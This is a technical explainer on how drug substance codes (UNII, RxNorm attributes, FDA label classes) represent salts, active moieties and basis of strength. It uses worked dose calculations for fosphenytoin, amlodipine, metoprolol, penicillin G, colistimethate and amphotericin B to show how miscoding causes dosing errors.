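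The FDA and USP also wrote their definitions for different purposes. USP uses the active moiety to name products, while the FDA uses its definition to help decide which new drugs are temporarily protected from competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Active Ingredient* notes that derivatives of the same core molecule may or may not differ in clinically significant ways. A shared active moiety therefore doesn't make two drugs interchangeable. For example, the blood-pressure drug enalapril is an ester of enalaprilat, so enalapril tablets and enalaprilat injections have the same active moiety under the FDA's definition, but their doses are very different.

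### Fosphenytoin in both systems

In RxNorm, fosphenytoin sodium is 82806 and fosphenytoin is 72236, according to the NCATS records for the two substances. RxNorm's link and the label's link start from the same salt and end at different drugs:

RxNorm: fosphenytoin sodium (82806) → fosphenytoin (72236)

FDA label: fosphenytoin sodium (7VLR55452Z) → phenytoin (6158TKW0C5)

A program that groups drugs by RxNorm ingredient keeps fosphenytoin and phenytoin separate, while one that groups them by the FDA's active moieties combines them. Combining them is useful for an allergy check, because people who are hypersensitive to phenytoin must not receive Cerebyx, a brand of fosphenytoin. It is dangerous when setting an infusion rate, because the two drugs have different limits. For adults, the FDA's *CEREBYX (fosphenytoin sodium) injection, for intravenous or intramuscular use* label allows a rate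 equivalent to 150 mg of phenytoin sodium per minute, while the limit for injectable phenytoin is 50 mg per minute. The literature list in the NCATS record includes a 2001 article titled "Cardiac arrest after fast intravenous infusion of phenytoin mistaken for fosphenytoin".

The strength of fosphenytoin needs equal care. Its US labels give doses in phenytoin sodium equivalents (PE), and according to Pfizer's *fosphenytoin sodium* prescribing information, 1.5 mg of fosphenytoin sodium counts as 1 mg PE. The ratio follows from the molecular weights, since each molecule of fosphenytoin yields one molecule of phenytoin:

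406.24 (fosphenytoin sodium) / 274.25 (phenytoin sodium) ≈ 1.48.

The same calculation for the heptahydrate gives about 1.94, so the 1.5 holds only for the salt without water.

A solution of 50 mg PE per mL therefore contains about 75 mg of fosphenytoin sodium per mL. American labels give the strength as 50 mg PE per mL. In Canada, Searchlight Pharma's *Product Monograph PrCEREBYX* (2022) lists "75 mg/mL" under the drug's name and gives 50 mg/mL of phenytoin sodium as the equivalent. An agent that compares only the drug name and the first strength listed will conclude that the two countries sell different strengths.

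The coded part of Glenmark's label gives the strength as 50 mg per mL without the letters "PE". Only the UNII for phenytoin sodium, in the reference substance field, shows what those milligrams measure. Suppose a doctor orders 1,000 mg PE. The correct volume is

1,000 / 50 = 20 mL.

An agent that overlooks the reference substance might assume that the 50 mg refers to fosphenytoin sodium. It would convert the order to 1,500 mg of that salt and calculate

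1,500 / 50 = 30 mL,

which is an overdose of 50%. The FDA-approved label tells staff that they don't need to adjust for molecular weight when they switch between the two drugs.

The overdoses that regulators and safety groups have publicized were larger and had a different cause. Early vials prominently displayed only the concentration, 50 mg PE/mL, and some health workers mistook this for the content of the whole vial. The vials held 100 mg PE in 2 mL or 500 mg PE in 10 mL. A health worker preparing a 500 mg PE dose who believed that each vial held 50 mg PE would draw up ten vials, which would give the patient double the intended dose with the small vials and ten times the intended dose with the large ones.

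In 1999, *Re: Cerebyx (fosphenytoin sodium injection)*, a letter from the manufacturer, Parke-Davis, described massive overdoses, some fatal, and announced vial and carton labels that emphasized the total content. The errors continued. In a 2008 alert, NCC MERP, a national council on medication errors, traced them back to the drug's approval in 1996 and noted that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) had been publishing warnings for almost a decade. Drug Topics' *FDA and ISMP warn of fosphenytoin overdoses* (2008) reported that massive overdoses were still occurring. The FDA and ISMP urged hospitals to check the screens on their automated dispensing cabinets and the labels on their shelves.

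More precise substance codes wouldn't have prevented these overdoses, because the staff had the right drug and misread the amount. The current label suggests that computer systems show the total in the vial, such as "500 mg PE/10 mL", instead of the concentration. An agent that prepares an order or describes a vial to a nurse can do the same if it has kept the vial's volume.

### How UNIIs reach RxNorm

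The National Library of Medicine takes the UNIIs in RxNorm directly from the ingredient data of labels on DailyMed and stores them in RXNCONSO, RxNorm's file of names. In rows with the source MTHSPL (the FDA's structured labels) and the term type SU, the CODE column normally contains a UNII. A program that has the UNII 7VLR55452Z can search for it in those rows and read the RxCUI from the same row. NDCList's *Fosphenytoin sodium* page lists RxCUI 82806 for that UNII in the June 2026 data.

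The UNII a program looks up determines which RxNorm ingredient it reaches. On Glenmark's label, the active ingredient's UNII leads to 82806, which RxNorm links to fosphenytoin, while the active moiety's UNII leads to phenytoin. Fosphenytoin and phenytoin are both valid RxNorm ingredients, so two hospitals that say they store "the RxNorm ingredient" could record the same injection as different drugs. A program that needs RxNorm's parent should start from the active ingredient's UNII and follow RxNorm's link.

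The crosswalk also has gaps because NLM collects UNIIs from labels, so a substance can have a UNII but no RxCUI. This appears to be true of fosphenytoin sodium heptahydrate, for which NDCList gives no RxNorm code. An agent could use the code for fosphenytoin sodium instead, but it should record the substitution because that code omits the water of hydration.

Some biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or organisms, have no UNII in the CODE column. Under its naming guidance, the FDA adds a four-letter suffix to the names of many biologics, as in adalimumab-atto, to distinguish versions from different manufacturers. For names that the guidance affects, the column instead contains a biological drug substance code, which NLM takes from a separate indexing file on DailyMed. A program that treats every value in the column as a UNII will look up these codes in the wrong system.

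GSRS may have an entry for a biologic with a suffix even when RxNorm lists no UNII for it, so an agent may have to look for the UNII in GSRS itself. GSRS can define complex biologics, including brentuximab vedotin (7XL5ISS668), a cancer drug that joins an antibody to a toxin.

### Strength, dose form, route and release

A UNII does not encode strength, dose form, route or speed of release. Glenmark's label covers a 2 mL vial and a 10 mL vial, which have different product codes but the same UNIIs. The label gives the concentration in a quantity field, and the dose form ("injection, solution") and routes (intravenous and intramuscular) in other fields.

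A UNII doesn't distinguish products by how quickly they release the drug. For example, the FDA's record for phenytoin sodium lists "Phenytoin sodium extended", the name for slow-release capsules, and a name for the injectable drug under the same UNII, 4182431BJH. An agent that has stored only that code can't tell whether the patient takes the capsules or receives the injection.

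## Which substance the milligrams measure

A strength of 5 mg is ambiguous unless the substance is specified. Amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, usually comes in US tablets as a salt, amlodipine besylate. Five milligrams of that salt contain about 3.6 mg of amlodipine, so a program that confuses the two miscalculates the amount by more than a quarter.

The basis of strength is the substance whose amount the stated strength measures. SNOMED International's *Ingredient Strength Attributes* page defines strength as the amount of this substance in one "whole" of the product. The whole may be a tablet, a vial or a milliliter.

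About half of drug products contain the free acid or base, according to *Pattern*, from the EDM Council, an industry association that maintains a formal model of IDMP (the international standards for identifying medicines). For these products, the strength gives the amount of the substance that the product contains. For the other half, a program has to find out which substance the strength refers to before it compares two strengths or calculates a dose.

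### Converting between a salt and its moiety

The conversion works by counting molecules. Dividing the mass of the moiety by its molar mass (the mass of one mole, a fixed number of molecules) gives the number of moles. A formula unit is the smallest group of ions and molecules that makes up the salt. If each one contains *n* moieties, the number of moles of salt is the number of moles of moiety divided by *n*. Multiplying by the molar mass of the salt gives its mass:

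mass of salt = mass of moiety × (molar mass of salt ÷ (*n* × molar mass of moiety)).

One amlodipine product in the EDM Council's examples contains amlodipine mesylate monohydrate, a different salt, with one molecule of water. The molar masses are about 408.88 for amlodipine, 96.11 for the acid that forms the salt and 18.02 for water, which add up to 523.01. Each formula unit contains one amlodipine, so *n* is 1, and 5 mg of amlodipine corresponds to

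5 × (523.01 / 408.88) ≈ 6.40 mg.

The EDM Council gives 6.41 mg, about 0.2% more than the formula does, which is too large a difference to come from rounding the molar masses to two decimals. The EDM Council doesn't show how it got the figure. A manufacturer might weigh out slightly more powder to allow for impurities or extra moisture, or somebody may have rounded an intermediate step. The same page also gives a slightly high figure for the cancer drug Nexavar: 275 mg of sorafenib tosylate for 200 mg of sorafenib, while the formula gives 274 mg.

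Neither difference matters to a patient, but an agent that uses the formula to check a label shouldn't expect an exact match. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent would accept both figures and still catch a mistake such as leaving out the water in the mesylate, which gives 6.18 mg.

The number *n* matters for salts such as atorvastatin calcium, a cholesterol drug in which each calcium ion pairs with two atorvastatin molecules. With molar masses of about 1,155.36 for the salt and 558.64 for atorvastatin, 10 mg of atorvastatin corresponds to

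10 × (1,155.36 / (2 × 558.64)) ≈ 10.34 mg.

A program that omits the factor of 2 gets 20.68 mg, twice the correct amount. The name "atorvastatin calcium" doesn't show how many atorvastatin molecules there are for each calcium ion, so the program needs the chemical formula from a substance record.

### ACTIB, ACTIM and ACTIR

The FDA's *Structured Product Labeling (SPL) Implementation Guide with Validation Procedures* (2023) describes a US label format in which each active ingredient has a class code for the basis of strength as well as its UNIIs. The class code shows whether the quantity measures the active ingredient itself, its active moiety or a reference substance.

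| Class code | Basis of strength | Example | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIB | The active ingredient itself | Cetirizine hydrochloride tablet, 10 mg | Cetirizine hydrochloride |
| ACTIM | The active moiety | Norvasc tablet, 10 mg | Amlodipine |
| ACTIR | A reference substance | Fosphenytoin sodium injection, 50 mg/mL | Phenytoin sodium |

Norvasc is a brand of amlodipine besylate. Its label, quoted on the EDM Council's *DailyMed* page, describes the tablets as "equivalent to 2.5, 5, and 10 mg of amlodipine". By the formula, the 10 mg tablet contains about 13.9 mg of the besylate.

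To read a strength correctly, a program should first check the class code. If the code is ACTIB, it should pair the number with the UNII of the active ingredient; if ACTIM, with that of the active moiety; and if ACTIR, with that of the reference substance. A program that always uses the active ingredient will read cetirizine's strength correctly but misread those of Norvasc and fosphenytoin.

The EDM Council uses the same codes differently from US labels. In its amlodipine example, the mesylate salt has the code ACTIR and amlodipine has ACTIM, so one tablet has two codes. A US label has one class code for each active ingredient, and for Norvasc that code belongs to the besylate even though the milligrams measure amlodipine. An agent that combines data from both sources needs a separate rule for each.

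### RxNorm's strength attributes

Before 2018, RxNorm users had to infer the basis of strength from the wording of a product's standard name. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Aligns with International Drug Models by Adding New Attributes* (2018) announced seven new attributes, which are named values that RxNorm stores with an entry. Three of them covered the substances:

- RXN_BOSS_AI gave the active ingredient.
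- RXN_BOSS_AM gave the active moiety.
- RXN_BOSS_FROM showed which of the two the strength measured, with the value "AI" or "AM".

The other four split the strength into a numerator and a denominator, each with a number and a unit, so software no longer had to extract "10 MG" from a name.

At first, all seven attributes belonged to the clinical drug component, the entry for an ingredient and its strength without a dose form. The National Library of Medicine's *September Release* (2021) moved the three substance attributes to the full product, generic or branded. It also shortened the names of two of them to RXN_AI and RXN_AM, and replaced the substance names they contained with RxCUIs. The four strength attributes stayed with the component.

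When the component "amlodipine 10 MG" included the active ingredient, every product built on it had to have the same active ingredient. Since the move, a tablet and a capsule that share the component can have different salts.

NLM's example is RxCUI 597987, "amlodipine 10 MG / atorvastatin 10 MG Oral Tablet", a combination for patients who need both drugs. Before the change, a program found the text "Amlodipine Besylate" under the amlodipine component. Now it finds this value under the tablet:

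RXN_AI = {329526} 104416.

The number in curly brackets stands for the component, "amlodipine 10 MG", and the number after it stands for the active ingredient, amlodipine besylate. The tablet has six such values.

| Component | RXN_AI | RXN_AM | RXN_BOSS_FROM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine 10 MG (329526) | 104416, amlodipine besylate | 17767, amlodipine | AM |
| Atorvastatin 10 MG (597970) | 83366, atorvastatin calcium | 83367, atorvastatin | AM |

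Both strengths therefore measure the moiety. The brackets are necessary because a database may return the six values in any order, and "AM" alone doesn't show which drug it belongs to. To get a strength it can calculate with, a program takes the component's code from the brackets and uses it to look up the number and unit.

Software written before September 2021 may still look for RXN_BOSS_AI under the component. It will find nothing there, and it shouldn't treat the empty result as a sign that the product has no salt. NLM introduced the change in phases and initially left out several inhaled gases and multivitamins, so a program also needs to handle products that lack the new values.

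According to the National Library of Medicine's *Appendix 4*, RXN_BOSS_FROM allows only "AI" (active ingredient) and "AM" (active moiety), so it has no counterpart to the ACTIR code on labels. For fosphenytoin sodium, strength is stated as the amount of phenytoin sodium, which is neither the active ingredient nor the active moiety. An agent that handles such a drug has to take the basis of strength from the label.

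RxNorm may also omit the water in a hydrated salt. Mylan's *Amlodipine Besylate/Atorvastatin Calcium* label lists atorvastatin calcium trihydrate, but the active ingredient in NLM's record is atorvastatin calcium. Ten milligrams of atorvastatin corresponds to about 10.8 mg of the trihydrate or 10.3 mg of the anhydrous salt. The dose of atorvastatin is the same, but an agent that has to report exactly what is in the tablet needs the label too.

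### When the product name leaves out the salt

As with escitalopram, the standard name "amlodipine 10 MG Oral Tablet" leaves out the salt, because NLM includes a salt in the name only when the strength is the amount of the salt.

Data from the June 2026 release follow this rule. NDCList's *Norvasc 10 mg Oral Tablet* page gives the standard name of RxCUI 212575 as "amlodipine 10 MG Oral Tablet [Norvasc]". The active ingredient is 104416, amlodipine besylate, and the basis of strength is "AM". NDCList's *Caduet 2.5 mg / 10 mg Oral Tablet* page shows the same pattern for both drugs in an older brand of the combination tablet, although RxNorm has listed that entry as obsolete since December 2020.

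Under NLM's rule, tablets of two different salts can share one clinical drug code. A tablet with 13.9 mg of amlodipine besylate and one with 12.8 mg of amlodipine mesylate monohydrate both contain 10 mg of amlodipine, so both would be "amlodipine 10 MG Oral Tablet". The Norvasc record shows only the besylate, so it confirms that the name leaves out the salt but isn't an example of two salts sharing a code.

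To find the salt, a program has to read RXN_AI and check the term type of the code it gets. The term type "precise ingredient" means that the tablet contains a specified form, such as a salt, while "ingredient" usually means that it contains the plain substance. The program can't tell these cases apart from the standard name alone, because a name without a salt fits both.

If two salts share a clinical drug, even this attribute describes only the shared entry, so it can't show which salt is in a particular patient's bottle. The National Drug Code on the package leads to the specific label. The FDA's validation rules generally require a company that resubmits data for an existing product code to keep the same active ingredients and strengths, so the code is a fairly stable way to identify the salt.

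The naming rule covers standard names only. RxNorm also stores synonyms, and some of them combine the name of the salt with the amount of the moiety. NDCList's *RxNorm 597974* page, for example, lists these three names for one product:

- amlodipine 2.5 MG / atorvastatin 20 MG Oral Tablet
- amlodipine (as amlodipine besylate) 2.5 MG / atorvastatin (as atorvastatin calcium) 20 MG Oral Tablet
- amLODIPine besylate 2.5 MG / atorvastatin calcium 20 MG Oral Tablet

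The capital letters in "amLODIPine" help readers distinguish it from similar drug names. Taken literally, the last name would mean 2.5 mg of amlodipine besylate, or 1.8 mg of amlodipine, but the tablet contains 2.5 mg of amlodipine. A language model that retrieves this synonym can therefore calculate the wrong dose, even though the synonym is a valid RxNorm name. The model should take the basis of strength from the attributes.

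### The USP salt policy

The mismatch in that last name is also common on US labels. For example, Norvasc's nonproprietary name is amlodipine besylate, but its labeled strength is the amount of amlodipine. USP adopted a policy to prevent such mismatches in new drugs, effective May 1, 2013. The policy applies to the titles of USP's product monographs, which are quality standards. Those titles usually become the products' nonproprietary names.

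Under the policy, both the name and the strength use the active moiety. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Naming of Drug Products Containing Salt Drug Substances* (2015), gives the example of a made-up hydrochloride labeled "newdrug tablets", 100 mg, instead of "newdrug hydrochloride tablets", 123.7 mg. The FDA expects this to reduce medication errors and to make dose calculations easier when a patient switches between products that contain different salts, such as an injection and a tablet.

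The label still gives the amount of the salt, because the FDA asks companies to add an equivalency statement, such as "10 mg (equivalent to 10.5 mg New Drug Hydrochloride USP)". An agent that reads the label can take the conversion from this statement without using molar masses. It has to record each number with its substance, because a program that extracts the first drug name and the last number will record the salt's weight as the ingredient's strength.

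The policy has exceptions for cases where the salt is clinically important. The FDA's *Naming of Drug Products Containing Salt Drug Substances* (2017), a manual for its reviewers, allows the name to keep the salt for these reasons:

- The drug is a simple salt and patients need all of it, as with lithium carbonate or potassium chloride.
- Scientific evidence shows that the salt changes how the body absorbs, distributes or eliminates the drug, in a way that affects which product a doctor chooses.
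- The drug comes with a clinically significant amount of sodium, potassium, magnesium or calcium. Sodium matters in heart failure, for example, and FDA training slides give penicillin G sodium as a case.
- There is significant evidence that the other part of the salt could damage organs, disturb the body's acid balance or cause allergic reactions.

A company can argue for an exception, but the FDA decides. When the FDA grants one, both the name and the strength refer to the salt. Esters follow a different rule. Under USP's narrower definition of the active moiety, a product that contains an ester keeps the ester's full name.

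There are also exceptions for consistency and safety. If a tablet approved before May 2013 has the salt in its name and its strength is stated as the weight of the salt, a new capsule of the same salt keeps that convention. An agent therefore can't work out the basis of strength from the approval date, because a capsule approved in 2026 may have an old-style name.

USP and the FDA did not apply the policy to existing products and planned to change older names only if safety required it, presumably because renaming a familiar drug can itself cause errors. The guidance also covers only certain prescription drugs. It excludes nonprescription drugs, such as cetirizine, and biologics licensed under a separate law.

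Labels for older drugs are still inconsistent about including the salt in the title. Greenstone's *Amlodipine Besylate and Atorvastatin Calcium* label has both salts in its title, while Prasco's *Amlodipine and Atorvastatin* label mentions them only in its text. An agent that infers the basis of strength from the title would treat these as tablets of different strengths.

The policy changed only product names. The active ingredient keeps its full name, and a company applying to sell a generic still has to show that it contains the same active ingredient as the original, so a generic of Norvasc approved this way must contain the besylate salt. This requirement makes it less likely that two salts will share a clinical drug code in the United States, but another salt can still reach the market through a separate application.

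### One ampoule, three stated strengths

Other countries have their own conventions, and the same product can have a different stated strength in each. Terlipressin is a synthetic hormone used to treat bleeding from swollen veins in the esophagus. The EDM Council's *Example* compares the names under which Sun Pharmaceuticals sells one terlipressin injection in three countries. The EDM Council warns that the data are illustrative and may be out of date.

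| Country | Product name | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Terlipressin acetate SUN 0.12 mg/ml | The salt, per milliliter |
| Sweden | Terlipressin SUN 1 mg | The salt, per ampoule |
| Netherlands | Terlipressin SUN 0.1 mg/ml | Terlipressin, per milliliter |

Each ampoule holds 8.5 mL. The names differ in the basis of strength and in whether the number is a total or a concentration, so a program has to convert both before it can compare them. The salt is terlipressin diacetate pentahydrate, with a molar mass of 1,437.55, and terlipressin has a molar mass of 1,227.39. The amount of terlipressin in each ampoule is then

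Sweden: 1 × (1,227.39 / 1,437.55) ≈ 0.85 mg

Netherlands: 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85 mg

United Kingdom: 0.12 × 8.5 × (1,227.39 / 1,437.55) ≈ 0.87 mg.

The British figure is about 2% high only because the manufacturer rounded the concentration. One milligram in 8.5 mL is 0.1176 mg/mL, which becomes 0.12 in the name. A tolerance of 1% would reject this match, so a program should allow more when a strength has only one or two significant digits.

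Confusing the two bases causes a larger error. Suppose a patient's Swedish record lists a dose of "terlipressin 1 mg", meaning one ampoule, and an agent prepares the order in the Netherlands. If it assumes that the milligrams measure terlipressin, it will calculate

1 / 0.1 = 10 mL,

when the patient should receive 8.5 mL. The order would be almost 18% too high and would require opening a second ampoule. The EDM Council describes more ordinary consequences, such as unnecessary questions and pharmacies rejecting prescriptions from abroad because the product appears to be a different one.

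The Swedish name also breaks the pattern of standard RxNorm names, because it leaves out the salt even though the number measures the salt. British data contain a similar name. In the National Health Service's medicines dictionary, NHSBSA's *Virtual Medicinal Product (VMP)* entry is named "Terlipressin 1mg/8.5ml solution for injection ampoules". But the ingredient is terlipressin acetate, and a separate field shows that the strength is "Based on Ingredient Substance". OpenPrescribing, which republishes the entry, gives the strength as 120 micrograms of terlipressin acetate per milliliter. Developers therefore can't apply RxNorm's naming rule to British or Swedish names.

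European regulators haven't settled on one solution. The European Medicines Agency requires every product record to include a reference strength, which is the strength expressed as a reference substance, even if it only repeats the ordinary strength. National agencies may not all accept this, according to a draft specification from HL7, an organization that develops standards for exchanging health data. Another HL7 draft has a separate field for the basis of strength, for records that list a salt as the ingredient but give the strength for the moiety. Its example is an antibiotic injection containing cefuroxime sodium, with a strength of 750 mg of cefuroxime per vial. If that field is empty, an agent should check the approved product information for the basis of strength before converting a dose.

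## What is lost when a salt is coded as its parent ingredient

An agent that codes metoprolol succinate as metoprolol still identifies the right base drug, which is enough for some tasks. But for some drugs, the salt can determine how much of the base drug each milligram contains, how often the patient takes it, or whether a nurse may inject it into a vein. For others, the choice of salt makes no difference that a patient would notice.

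### Mass: phenytoin and phenytoin sodium

US pharmacies sell the seizure medicine phenytoin both as the free acid and as its sodium salt. The oral suspension and the chewable tablets (Infatabs) contain the acid, while the extended-release capsules and the injection contain the salt, according to Pfizer's *Phenytoin Infatabs* label. The molar masses are 252.27 for the acid and 274.25 for the salt, so the share of phenytoin in the salt is

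252.27 / 274.25 ≈ 92%.

A 100 mg capsule of phenytoin sodium contains 92 mg of phenytoin, so 100 mg of the free acid provides almost 9% more drug than 100 mg of the salt. Pfizer puts the difference at about 8%.

Suppose a patient who takes 300 mg of phenytoin sodium a day in capsules goes into the hospital and needs a feeding tube. If the record lists only "phenytoin 300 mg daily", a nurse will probably switch to the suspension, which contains 25 mg of phenytoin per mL, and measure out 300 / 25 = 12 mL. But the capsules provided 276 mg of phenytoin, so the matching volume is about 11 mL.

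For most drugs, an extra milliliter in twelve would hardly matter. Phenytoin is different because the liver enzymes that break it down become saturated at ordinary doses. Once the blood level is steady, the body clears as much drug each day as the patient takes. If *R* is the daily dose and *C* the concentration in the blood, then

*R* = *V*max × *C* / (*K*m + *C*), and so *C* = *K*m × *R* / (*V*max − *R*).

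*V*max is the most phenytoin the patient can clear in a day, and *K*m is the concentration at which the patient clears half that amount. As the dose approaches *V*max, the concentration rises steeply. For a hypothetical small adult with a *V*max of 350 mg a day and a *K*m of 4 mg per liter, the two products give

capsules: 4 × 276 / (350 − 276) ≈ 15 mg per liter

suspension: 4 × 300 / (350 − 300) = 24 mg per liter.

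Doctors usually aim for 10 to 20 mg per liter. The switch would raise this patient's level by about 60%, into a range where people become unsteady and confused. In a patient with a *V*max of 500 mg, the same switch would raise the level from 4.9 to 6 mg per liter, which is unlikely to be toxic.

An older Dilantin label, republished by HealthyPlace (2019), includes a warning that a dose increase of 10% or more can raise the drug's blood level disproportionately and cause intoxication. According to a newer version on PrescriberPoint, patients who switch forms may need a dose adjustment and blood tests. The level can take seven to ten days to settle after a change, so the patient may already be home when symptoms start.

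The FDA label for the capsules recommends a starting dose of 100 mg three times a day, and Pfizer's *Dilantin Infatabs* label recommends two 50 mg tablets three times a day. Both come to 300 mg a day, even though the tablets provide more phenytoin. This is reasonable for a new patient, whose doctor will adjust the dose anyway, but it is a risk for someone who is stable on one form and switches to the other. Switching can also change the schedule, because some patients take the extended-release capsules once a day, while Infatabs are not for once-a-day dosing.

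### Release: metoprolol tartrate and metoprolol succinate

Metoprolol tartrate tablets release the drug quickly, and patients usually take them at least twice a day. Metoprolol succinate comes in extended-release tablets taken once a day. The slow release comes from the tablet's design rather than the succinate itself. According to FDA's *Metoprolol Succinate Extended-release Tablets* label, each tablet contains many small pellets that release metoprolol over the day. But in the United States, the salt's name is often the only sign of which kind of tablet a doctor meant.

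A patient who takes 50 mg of the tartrate twice a day for high blood pressure gets 100 mg a day. According to NDCList's *FDA Label for Metoprolol Succinate*, a doctor who switches this patient to the succinate should keep the same daily total, which means one 100 mg tablet. If both entries in the record are coded as metoprolol, an agent may take the strength from the new prescription and the schedule from the old one:

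100 mg × 2 = 200 mg a day.

The opposite mistake is to dispense the tartrate for an order of "metoprolol 100 mg once daily". The total daily dose is correct, but the drug is released all at once and its effect may wear off before the next dose. Advice about swallowing the tablets also depends on the form. Patients can split the scored succinate tablets but must not crush or chew them, because that would destroy the slow release.

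The FDA has approved both salts of metoprolol for high blood pressure and angina, but only the succinate for heart failure. PrescriberPoint's *Metoprolol Succinate (metoprolol succinate)* page lists its purpose there as reducing hospital stays and deaths from cardiovascular causes. A program that checks whether heart-failure patients are on a recommended drug therefore needs records that specify the salt. Optum's *Metoprolol succinate*, a list of RxNorm codes for such checks, excludes every metoprolol code that isn't specific to the succinate. A patient whose record has only the ingredient code would fail the check even while taking the succinate.

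The strength of the succinate tablets is misleading too. The FDA label gives these amounts:

| Strength on the label | Metoprolol succinate in the tablet |
|---|---|
| 25 mg | 23.75 mg |
| 50 mg | 47.5 mg |
| 100 mg | 95 mg |
| 200 mg | 190 mg |

The labeled strength of a metoprolol succinate tablet is the equivalent amount of metoprolol tartrate, which the tablet doesn't contain. A 100 mg tablet of either salt therefore has about 78 mg of metoprolol base. This convention makes switching between the salts easy, but it doesn't fit the way RxNorm describes strength.

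NDCList's *Metoprolol succinate 100 mg 24HR Extended Release Oral Tablet* page gives the standard name of RxCUI 866412 as "24 HR metoprolol succinate 100 MG Extended Release Oral Tablet". It lists the basis of strength as "AI" and the active ingredient as metoprolol succinate. Read literally, this entry means the tablet contains 100 mg of the succinate, about 5% more than the actual amount. RxNorm's basis-of-strength field has no value for a third substance such as the tartrate, and the same limitation affects fosphenytoin.

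One of the tablet's synonyms gives the correct amounts, listing 95 mg of the succinate as equivalent to 100 mg of the tartrate, but the tablet's attributes are misleading. For the combination of amlodipine and atorvastatin, the attributes were right and a synonym was misleading. Since either field can mislead, an agent that needs the exact mass should check the label.

RxNorm used to name extended-release metoprolol tablets after the tartrate. The National Library of Medicine renamed them after the succinate in March 2013 but kept their RxCUIs. A record from 2012 and one from 2014 can therefore have the same code but name different salts for the same tablet. SNOMED CT still calls the product "Metoprolol tartrate (as metoprolol succinate) 100 mg prolonged-release oral tablet". A language model that searches for "metoprolol tartrate" could retrieve this name and choose the extended-release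 tablet by mistake.

### Route: penicillin G potassium and penicillin G benzathine

Penicillin G potassium dissolves in water, and hospitals infuse it into a vein when a patient quickly needs a high level of penicillin in the blood. Penicillin G benzathine barely dissolves, so an injection deep into a muscle forms a deposit that releases penicillin for weeks, and a single dose can cure early syphilis.

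The same suspension can kill a patient if it enters a vein. Pfizer's *Bicillin L-A* label has a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, that forbids intravenous use of the benzathine salt and cites reports of cardiorespiratory arrest and death after accidental injection into a vein. According to Infection Control Today, the manufacturer at the time also printed the new warning in red capital letters on the cartons and syringes and wrote to doctors.

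The usual dose of the benzathine salt for early syphilis is 2.4 million units. Bicillin L-A has 600,000 units per mL, so the dose is

2,400,000 / 600,000 = 4 mL, into a muscle.

Now suppose the order lists only "penicillin G 2.4 million units". A premixed bag of the potassium salt, which NDCList's *NDC to RxNorm Crosswalk 0338-1025 Penicillin G Potassium* page describes, contains 2 million units in 50 mL, or 40,000 units per mL. An agent that chose this product would calculate

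2,400,000 / 40,000 = 60 mL, into a vein.

The arithmetic is correct, and 2.4 million units is an ordinary amount of either salt, so a dose check would not catch the mistake. The patient would clear the potassium salt within hours, and the infection would probably persist. No conversion factor can correct this kind of error, because the products differ in where and how quickly the penicillin is released.

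An agent can't infer the salt from a diagnosis of syphilis alone. When syphilis has spread to the nervous system, doctors use intravenous penicillin G, because the benzathine salt doesn't reach a high enough level in the fluid around the brain. The product Bicillin C-R, which combines the benzathine salt with penicillin G procaine, is labeled as not for treating syphilis.

RxNorm's name for an injectable product doesn't always specify whether the drug goes into a muscle or a vein. For example, NDCList's *Penicillin G benzathine 600,000 UNT in 1 mL Prefilled Syringe* page gives a standard name that includes the salt, concentration, volume and container, but not the route. Without the word "benzathine", an agent can't tell from the name that the syringe is for intramuscular use only.

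### Units: colistimethate sodium and colistin

Colistin is an old antibiotic that doctors now use mainly against bacteria that resist other drugs. The injection contains colistimethate sodium, a prodrug of colistin. US manufacturers state its strength as colistin base activity. PDR's *Coly-Mycin M* page gives this approximate conversion:

33 mg of colistin base activity = 80 mg of colistimethate sodium = 1 million international units.

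A US vial with 150 mg of colistin base activity contains about 364 mg of colistimethate sodium, or 4.5 million units. That is about 2.4 mg of salt per mg of base activity, while the molar masses would give only about 1.5. Colistin products are mixtures of related molecules, and the official figures are based on how strongly a sample acts against bacteria. An agent therefore can't use the molar-mass formula for converting a salt to its moiety here.

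The maximum dose is 5 mg of colistin base per kilogram per day, according to Drugs.com's *Colistimethate Dosage* (2025). For a patient who weighs 60 kg, that is 300 mg, or two vials. A doctor who thinks in terms of the prodrug might order the equivalent amount, 727 mg of colistimethate sodium. If an agent then replaces the salt with its parent and leaves the number alone, the order changes as follows:

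colistimethate sodium 727 mg → colistin 727 mg.

The new order calls for almost five vials, or 12 mg of colistin base per kilogram. Coding the salt as its parent ingredient has turned a correct dose into one more than double the maximum. An agent that changes the substance in an order should always check whether the dose number still applies.

People have made the same mistake without software. In June 2011, the National Alert Network's *Dosing confusion with colistimethate for injection* warned of serious or fatal errors. A doctor had ordered a dose measured as the prodrug, but the patient received the same number of milligrams measured as colistin base, developed kidney failure and later died. ISMP's president, Michael Cohen, told Drug Topics that ISMP had already heard about the dosing problem and decided to alert more organizations after the death. PDR now advises doctors to prescribe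 the drug only in terms of colistin base activity.

Both orders refer to the same vial, so a more specific code wouldn't settle the dose. NDCList's *Colistimethate Injection, Powder, For Solution* page gives the product's RxNorm name as "colistin 75 MG/ML Injectable Solution", with the code 1117522. The page also lists colistimethate, without the sodium, as the FDA's active moiety. The milligrams measure colistin, so an agent that assumes they measure the active moiety would be wrong.

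The UK National Health Service's medicines dictionary, which OpenPrescribing republishes, lists colistimethate injection vials in units (1 million or 2 million) rather than milligrams, under the parent entry "Colistin". A 1-million-unit vial has only 33 mg of colistin base activity, less than a quarter of the amount in a US vial, so "one vial of colistin" doesn't mean the same amount in both countries either.

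### Formulation: conventional and liposomal amphotericin B

Amphotericin B treats severe fungal infections. The conventional injection (Fungizone) contains the drug with deoxycholate, which helps it mix with water. AmBisome contains it in liposomes, which make it less toxic to the kidneys and allow higher doses. These products differ in formulation rather than salt, but coding either one as amphotericin B loses the distinction between them, just as coding a salt as its parent ingredient loses the distinction between salts.

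Nagel and Nguyen (2015), in *Amphotericin Toxicity*, give the usual daily doses as 1 to 1.5 mg per kilogram for the conventional drug and 5 mg per kilogram for the liposomal one. (AmBisome's US label recommends 3 to 6 mg per kilogram, depending on the infection.) Both come in 50 mg vials. For a patient who weighs 80 kg, the doses are:

| Product | Daily dose | For 80 kg | 50 mg vials |
|---|---|---|---|
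| Conventional | 1 to 1.5 mg/kg | 80 to 120 mg | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Liposomal | 5 mg/kg | 400 mg | 8 |

Eight vials of Fungizone could kill this patient, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which uses the same example.

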